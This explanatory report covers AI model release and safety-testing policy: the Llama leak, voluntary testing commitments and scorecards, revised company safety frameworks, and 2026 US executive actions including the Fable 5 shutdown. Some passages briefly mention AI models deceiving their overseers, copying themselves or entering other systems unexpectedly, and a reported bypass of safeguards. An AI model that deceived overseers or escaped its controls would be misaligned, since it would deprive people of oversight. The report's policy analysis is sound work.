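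Rivals responded within months. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* describes how Google declared a "code red" and rushed to release its own chatbot, Bard, which appeared in March 2023. Anthropic launched Claude at about the same time, roughly a year after training it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the contest "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood them. In June 2026 Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told Reuters that people still expect each release by one of the two companies to bring a release by the other.

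### Llama (2023): a week of restricted access

Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to combine open research with control over who took part. On 24 February 2023 it offered a family of models called LLaMA (later Llama) to researchers at universities, government agencies and charities, who had to apply and agree not to use the models commercially. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, the restriction was meant to prevent misuse. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the models beat GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a set of tests.

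Approved researchers received the weights themselves. A week later, someone on the internet forum 4chan posted a link to the whole package, and users copied it to other sites faster than Meta could have it taken down. One user proposed adding the download link to Meta's own project page, CyberScoop reported. In 2022, Stability AI had also lost control of the weights of Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from text. It first let people use the program only on a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, Solaiman notes.

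OpenAI's GPT-2 team had warned that every extra partner makes a leak more likely. As an illustration with invented figures, if each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one leaks is about 2% with four recipients, the number of research partners GPT-2 had, and 92% with 500. Careful vetting lowers the chance that each recipient leaks, but a programme meant to serve a whole research community will struggle to keep the number of recipients low.

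Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that most of the largest developers kept their models closed after the leak, while Meta said it would continue its open research. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 and allowed most companies to use them commercially, and it did much the same with Llama 3 in April 2024. The leak had ended restricted access after a week, and Meta dropped the restriction within five months. Open-weight models have stayed close behind the paid ones since then.

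### Who chooses which method

The six levels of the release gradient, from fully closed to fully open, fit three of these cases fairly well. GPT-3 was an API release, ChatGPT was a hosted one, and GPT-2 was a staged release that ended with the model available for download. The first version of Llama fits badly, because Meta restricted who could have the weights but had no control over what those people did with them. The gradient describes how much of a model is released but leaves out how many people receive it, which affects whether it leaks.

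When Solaiman published the gradient in February 2023, large companies tended to keep their models closed, and groups founded on openness tended to publish theirs. Meta broke that pattern the same year, despite its size. OpenAI had already moved from open to closed between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and in August 2025 it published the weights of two models, its first open language models since GPT-2. Size and founding ideals therefore predict the release method poorly. A company's source of income is probably a better predictor. OpenAI sells access to its models and would lose customers if it gave the best ones away, whereas Meta earns its money from advertising and lost little by publishing Llama.

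Developers still choose how to release their models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed giving part of that choice to a neutral "staged release board", which would decide who gets early access so that auditors would not have to worry about losing access after an unflattering report.

### From months of testing to days

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 before its launch in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate the company's newest models. The report cited eight people familiar with the work and described the testing as less thorough and less well resourced, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the change "reckless" and said that this was the time to be more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety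 tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety practices and pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, its written safety policy. The response addressed policy, but the eight people had described how much time they had.

Shorter testing is not always weaker testing. Automated tests can do in hours what once took weeks, and a small update to a model that testers already know needs less work than a new one. Comparing later models with GPT-4 also overstates the decline, because six months was long for OpenAI at the time. If that period ran up to the launch, it overlapped with the two weeks in which the company built and shipped ChatGPT. But some dangers take time to find. A tester who needs a month to learn how to get the best out of a model will miss things in a week, however many automated tests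 run alongside. The reports were about one company, and they are better evidence that testing time shrank than that testers missed any particular danger.

### What ended the waiting

The first stage of release lasted a week for Llama and 12 days for Stable Diffusion, but OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 for 17 months and Anthropic kept Claude to itself for about a year. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights, so nobody outside the companies could end the wait. The common summary of these years, that developers took short steps and rivals cut them shorter, is therefore only partly right about the steps being short.

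A rumour about a rival was clearly enough to hasten the release of ChatGPT. With GPT-2, OpenAI kept to its original schedule even though other developers had published larger models by November 2019, because it wanted to show what a complete staged release looked like. Competitors had still influenced an earlier stage of that release. In May 2019, OpenAI listed the likelihood that others would copy the model among its reasons for releasing the second size. In the Llama case, one recipient shared a file, and no rival was involved.

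Control over access became the main safeguard for the models that companies sold. It also made short testing easier to defend, because a developer that runs its own model can correct a fault after launch. But the industry never adopted this safeguard as a rule. Meta and OpenAI also released open models, whose safety depends almost entirely on testing before release. Where companies keep control, the safeguard is only as good as their monitoring, and outsiders can't see the usage records. OpenAI stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, which the public knows because OpenAI chose to publish it.

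## Have developers kept their voluntary promises about testing before release?

The leading developers have done much of what they promised, but often late and with gaps, and several have since rewritten the most burdensome promises. Clear breaches are rare, mainly because the promises were vague and nobody was responsible for checking whether developers kept them.

### What the companies promised

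The White House obtained the first set of promises on 21 July 2023, when seven American companies signed eight commitments meant to ensure that their products were safe before release, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Nine more companies signed later. The main testing promise concerns red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its faults.

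The second set of promises came out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where companies and governments agreed to work together on testing. The third and most detailed set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

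| Promise | Date | Companies | What it says about testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Red-teaming by staff and outside experts; public reports on capabilities, limits and safety tests |
| | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | The same |
| | July 2024 | Apple | The same |
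| Bletchley statement on testing | 2 November 2023 | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | Rigorous assessment before and after deployment; collaboration with governments |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu | A published safety framework with risk thresholds; no development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risks below them |

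The wording gives companies considerable discretion. The White House text of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets each company set its own thresholds and change its approach as the science develops, provided that it explains any change publicly.

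### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that kept the original wording. They judged the 16 signatories on each indicator using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

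The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The differences between commitments were just as wide:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of content | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
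| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

Weight security was the weakest area by either of the two averages that Wang and colleagues give, 17% and 22.9%. The averages differ only because of Palantir, a data-analysis company, which scores zero in the paper's text but gets full marks in its detailed table.

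The red-teaming score is the most relevant to testing before release. Seven of the 16 companies had published evidence that their own staff attacked their models, and eight had evidence that outside testers did. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had evidence of testing for all the risks that the White House had listed, such as biological weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself. They were also the only companies credited with sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements with the American AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed CAISI.

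The highest score is the least informative, because a company that makes no audio or images automatically passes the watermarking indicators, which are worth four of the 30 points. Apple scored four points in total across all eight commitments, so a company that made no audio or image models and had done nothing would have tied with it.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company had kept a promise, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Companies had promised to publish information under only one commitment, public reporting, so a firm with excellent security might sensibly say little about its security. For public reporting, a missing document is itself the failure. The study's most solid negative finding therefore seems to be that only five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations of their flagship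 models.

It is harder to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Early signatories also did better than later ones, but only because six of the seven belong to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. Large developers with safety teams may already have been doing what they promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each promise six months after making it, partly so that outsiders can see what the companies would have done anyway.

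### The 2026 grades

The study stops at the end of 2024. The most widely reported scorecard since then is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. The institute is a campaigning organisation that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so it is not neutral, but it does not set the grades alone. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on public data and information the companies supplied. They used 37 indicators in six areas and converted the results into American school grades, four of which appear here beside the overall grade.

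| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | D |
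| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, OpenAI's grade has fallen from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F, while Meta's has risen from D to D+.

These grades also reward disclosure, so the lowest ones need careful interpretation. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, NDTV reports, and Mistral said that the index did not suit its approach of publishing models for others to download and modify. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves. Still, Mistral and xAI both accepted the Seoul commitments, which include public transparency about safety, and not answering the survey does little to keep that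 promise.

### Access for the British testers

The Bletchley summit is the hardest case to judge because it is unclear whether companies made a promise about testing there. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official statement of the session, records general agreement that developers and governments should test models before and after deployment. It makes governments responsible for outside tests of models developed in their own countries, which for most of these companies meant the United States. It contains no promise of any access for the British institute. Yet ministers told Parliament that companies at the summit had committed to letting the institute test their models before deployment.

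The disagreement became public within months. In February 2024, China Daily reported that people close to the companies had told the Financial Times that the institute's tests did not legally oblige the companies to change or delay a release. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that the companies had agreed to government testing before release and that his staff were putting that agreement into practice.

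In April 2024 Politico reported that, of four leading developers, only the London-based Google DeepMind had given the institute early access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, and Anthropic had already released Claude 3, then among the strongest models available. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta objected to separate checks in every country and said that his company's main relationship was with the American institute. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that the British government, when asked whether it would make such commitments compulsory, replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

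The UK AI Safety Institute's access to models did improve. By November 2024 it had tested 16 models, including one from OpenAI (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). That total probably includes models already on sale, since the institute had tested public models that April. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement (The Star, 2026, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*).

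On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that comparable American organisations did get access, and that this was the first major model kept from the British testers before launch. Anthropic gave no public reason. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the British government avoided criticising the company and pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a few days earlier.

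*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) may have given a fuller explanation later that month. It reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from the British institute until American testing was complete. If so, it is a little unfair to blame the companies alone, because a government with far more power over them wanted something that conflicted with their promise to Britain. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that the British institute had more capacity than its American counterpart.

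### Three models without papers

When outside testers cannot see a model, the developer's own report is the main evidence that anyone tested it. In 2025, three large developers each released an important model without such a report.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. The company said the release was experimental, that it had tested the model internally, and that it would publish documentation at general availability. But within a week anyone with a free account could use the model, which is what general availability ordinarily means. Google published a short card in mid-April. Critics complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities, and Google published a much fuller technical report in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied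 that it was honouring them.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because this was not a frontier model. That argument has some merit, since OpenAI had a stronger reasoning model, o3, almost ready, and the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than their predecessors. But the Seoul commitments are broader and also cover models that match the most advanced ones. OpenAI was also retiring GPT-4.5, which had a system card, from its developer service, saying that GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many tasks. A month later, OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page.

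xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and called it the most intelligent model in the world, so it could hardly claim that the model was too minor for a report. It published none at launch. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not release the results. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI in public, less than three months after OpenAI had skipped the system card for GPT-4.1. xAI finally published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. On the same day it finished its safety framework, which the Seoul commitments had required by February and which had existed only as a draft when Grok 4 came out.

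None of this shows that the companies skipped the tests, but a late report makes outside checking much less useful, since people can't object to a release using evidence that arrives six weeks later. Google and OpenAI each relied on a label they had applied themselves ("experimental", "not a frontier model"), and the promises gave no one else the power to overrule it.

### Loosening the frameworks

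Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the three companies with detailed safety frameworks when METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, first published *Common Elements*, its comparison of such frameworks. The Seoul commitments asked the other signatories to write one too. A framework binds a company only until the company changes it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have changed theirs.

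OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the same week it launched GPT-4.1. It added a clause allowing it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

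The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause is that waiting prevents less harm once a rival has released the same capability. Anthropic had included a similar footnote in its own policy in 2024. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the clause's conditions are met. And if every company may relax its requirements until they are only slightly stricter than those of the least careful company, that company sets the standard for all of them.

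Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, promised to pause training stronger models if the company's safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now expects to hold back on its own only if it has a significant lead over competitors and believes the danger of a catastrophe is serious. It promises instead to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards.

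Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that it would help nobody for one company to stop while its rivals continued, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports his argument when there are many rivals, but not when there is only one. But leads at the top of the market are short, so a promise that applies only to a company with a significant lead will seldom apply to anyone. Chris Painter of METR warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

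The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute fears that each retreat will put pressure on other companies to lower their standards, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that companies were backing away from promises to release new systems only with adequate safeguards (Min (2026), *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*).

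Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, whose signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But the commitments also allow a company to change its approach if it explains why publicly, and Anthropic did. I think the most defensible reading is that Anthropic followed the procedure for changing its approach but dropped the substance of the commitment. Its prospectus describes a training delay, so it has not given up waiting altogether, but that delay was voluntary and Anthropic can choose differently next time.

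### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI has been accused of breaking a framework that was still in force. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated, as a precaution, as "High" risk for cyberattacks under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, complained that the framework required extra safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI had released it without them. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes, for instance by deceiving its overseers, and are separate from the filters that stop customers from using it to hack.

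OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards apply only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without supervision. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it. The Midas Project rejected OpenAI's interpretation. Long-range autonomy is difficult to measure, so OpenAI's defence depends on its own proxy tests as well as its own reading of the framework.

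The complaint carried more weight than earlier ones because California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The state's attorney general, who enforces the law, would not say whether his office was investigating. OpenAI said it had complied, and GPT-5.3-Codex stayed on sale.

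## How did the United States go from repealing its rules to approving releases without a law?

In January 2025, President Donald Trump repealed the reporting duties that his predecessor had placed on AI developers. California, however, made large developers accountable for their own safety frameworks in January 2026 through SB 53. In June 2026, Trump's Commerce Department used an unpublished letter to take two of the world's strongest models off the market, and OpenAI then held back a launch at the government's request. Congress had passed no law giving anyone that power over releases.

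### Reporting duties and their repeal

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind companies only where an existing law allows it. This order's reporting requirements relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. Any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the weights, and how the model did in red-team tests. Biden also told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computers to train large models. These measures only required companies to notify the government, which gained no power to refuse a release.

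Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" and lists the administration's later steps, including a July 2025 plan to find and remove onerous regulations.

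The testing agreements survived the repeal because they did not depend on the order's reporting duties. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed them with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and under them the institute received major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements on 5 May 2026, after the institute had become CAISI. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for telling the public what the tests found.

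One of Biden's licensing rules also survived, almost by accident. In January 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models to any country, and it would normally have refused one for countries outside a short list of allies. In May 2025 the new administration said it would not enforce the rule. But National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* found in July 2026 that nobody had removed the text from the federal regulations, so officials could revive the rule without notice.

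### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Policy changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic says it then spent ten weeks working with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies as they developed a response. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it. So did Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, although he told reporters that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to Newsday.

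Much of the order concerns defence. Section 2 gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening government computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies can share information about software flaws and fix them. Section 3 contains all the provisions on releasing models and gives officials 60 days to carry them out.

Under section 3(a), officials must build a classified set of tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking service, consults other officials and decides how strong a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Hacking ability is the only criterion, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The amount of compute, which triggered Biden's reporting duties, is not considered.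 Because the tests are secret, developers cannot determine for themselves whether a model is covered, and the law firm Latham & Watkins tells its clients to expect to have to ask.

Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The order does not define trusted partners, but it mentions the security of critical infrastructure, so power companies and banks are likely examples.

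The order's official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), ends the 30 days when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) instead describes them as running up to the public release. Under the official text, the public could wait much longer. Suppose that Northfield, the invented company with the hacking-capable model Larch, gives officials access on 1 September and they use the whole period. Larch goes to trusted partners on 1 October, and the order sets no limit on how long that stage lasts. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) also interprets the order as contemplating a narrow release after the review instead of an immediate broad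 one.

Section 3(c) bars officials from treating section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It does not forbid them to use other laws, and section 5(a) preserves whatever authority the agencies already have. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so if a review of Larch ran to 60 days, Northfield could refuse further access but could not sue under the order.

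### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that used it for cyber defence. According to a Reuters report on the website teiss, a person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved its deployment.

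Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, and the company refused. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and had roughly 90 minutes to comply. A senior White House official told Politico that this was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

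The letter forbade Anthropic to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, under threat of criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the document an "is informed" letter. Exporters normally check published rules to see whether they need a licence, but with such a letter the Commerce Department can tell one company, confidentially, that it needs one from now on. The department had used the same kind of letter in April 2025 to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and the only public record was Nvidia's filing to investors, according to the National Law Review.

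The legal ground was a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. But the letter covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), so a German engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office needed a licence as much as a customer in Beijing. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this shutdown was the real aim, and that officials knew Anthropic would have no other way to comply. The earlier request to withdraw the model makes that plausible, though the letter gives no motive.

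Lawyers doubted that the regulation could be applied so broadly. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. In a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of the House of Representatives asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice, as the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had conducted no review and that none was required. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

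Anthropic complied and objected on the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other models on sale could do what Fable 5 had done. It added that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to such bypasses, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost every new model. Anthropic was an interested party, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point about Fable 5 in an open letter, and the government published no evidence to the contrary. Anthropic still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

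### The price of lifting the controls

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, so accounts put the shutdown at either 18 or 19 days.

In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity, and keep Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes its commitments in more detail. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company promised to give officials early access to the models and their safeguards, with its staff working beside the government's testers. It also promised to report serious bypasses quickly, set aside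 computing power for government research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

Most of these promises concern models that did not yet exist. The dispute was about one product, but to get it back Anthropic accepted a standing arrangement for its successors. It had strong commercial reasons to do so. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that the company was preparing to go public and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at will.

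The gain in safety is harder to judge. Anthropic built a new filter that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The Commerce Department had acted because of a weakness in the old safeguards, but according to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

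### A framework nobody outside can read

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August, and a White House official told Semafor that the government had finished it on time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details when officials invited them to a briefing in early August. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House then said it would keep the framework secret. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from showing models to foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because the White House reportedly asked in September for American testing to come first.

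The government has reasonable grounds for keeping some of the framework secret. Foreign governments would learn from a published hacking test what American officials fear most, and developers could train their models to stay just below the threshold. But De Mooy argues that the government can publish a threshold while hiding its methods. She notes that export rules for encryption have listed key lengths openly for decades, so companies can tell how the rules apply to them, while the assessments stay classified.

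Secrecy also seems to favour large firms. The government briefed the biggest developers, and Semafor pointed out that other companies face a complicated choice about whether to opt in to terms they have not read. Anthropic can assign a team to work alongside government testers, while a start-up with 40 employees may not know whom to ask. The trusted-partner stage could widen the gap, because the chosen firms get the strongest model weeks before their competitors. Nobody has published how the government helps to choose those firms.

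Large firms still bear most of the burden of review, because few others can afford to train a model near the frontier. A small company whose model is far below the threshold is not harmed by not knowing where the threshold is. The charge is more convincing for companies just behind the leaders and for smaller businesses that want to be trusted partners. It would be much weaker if the government published the threshold and the selection criteria.

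### The Accord and its deadlines

By September officials were also asking companies to change how they supervise themselves. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and "robust internal controls", and concludes that the United States is sticking to self-regulation.

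The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when Trump's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it owns. The White House statement, as Reuters reported it in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), set these dates:

| Step | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
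| Announce plans for technical controls that keep models from entering other systems in unexpected ways | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" to announce them |
| Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | 31 January 2027 | The companies "committed" |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim to" |

In the second step, the companies promise only "a roadmap and timeline" for the controls, according to a longer passage of the statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik. The controls themselves therefore have no date yet. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding.

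An outside auditor could still make a real difference, since many disputes over earlier promises arose because only the company had seen the evidence. But none of the four steps concerns the decision to release a model. A company could meet every deadline and then release a model that its new auditor considered unsafe, and the statement does not require the auditor to report to the government or the public.

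### The testing centre's small part

CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other civilian office in the American government, yet the June order does not mention it. The order assigns the benchmark to the NSA and the framework to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. They must consult several officials, including the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body.

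The centre was also underfunded and without a confirmed director in July, according to the Atlantic Council. A small budget and an acting head limit the number of tests it can run and leave it poorly placed to argue with a cabinet secretary, or with a company that can hire away its staff.

CAISI publishes findings about foreign models. The National Law Review cites its May 2026 estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. But the public learned CAISI's view of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, the company it had tested. CAISI has little reason to publish such a verdict itself, because it depends on developers' goodwill and could contradict the commerce secretary, who heads its own department.

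The Atlantic Council proposes giving CAISI the lead in safety reviews and letting the export control bureau restrict a model only on CAISI's written finding. According to its essay, developers may stop voluntarily sharing information with CAISI if what they share can lead to a ban. This problem already exists in a milder form, since CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June letter.

### Is this licensing?

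Transformer wrote within days of the June directive that the government had established a licensing regime. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, considered whether officials had singled out Anthropic or begun a new policy. He concluded on 29 June that it was a policy, after OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The fullest argument is in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October list of open questions, so the two represent one person's view.

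The administration's answer is section 3(c) of its order, which denies any licensing requirement. This is formally correct, since a developer that ignored the framework would break no law. But the events of June fit the pattern of de facto licensing. Anthropic refused a request and lost its best product for more than two weeks. OpenAI agreed to a request it received two weeks later. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which suggests that some kind of approval system existed.

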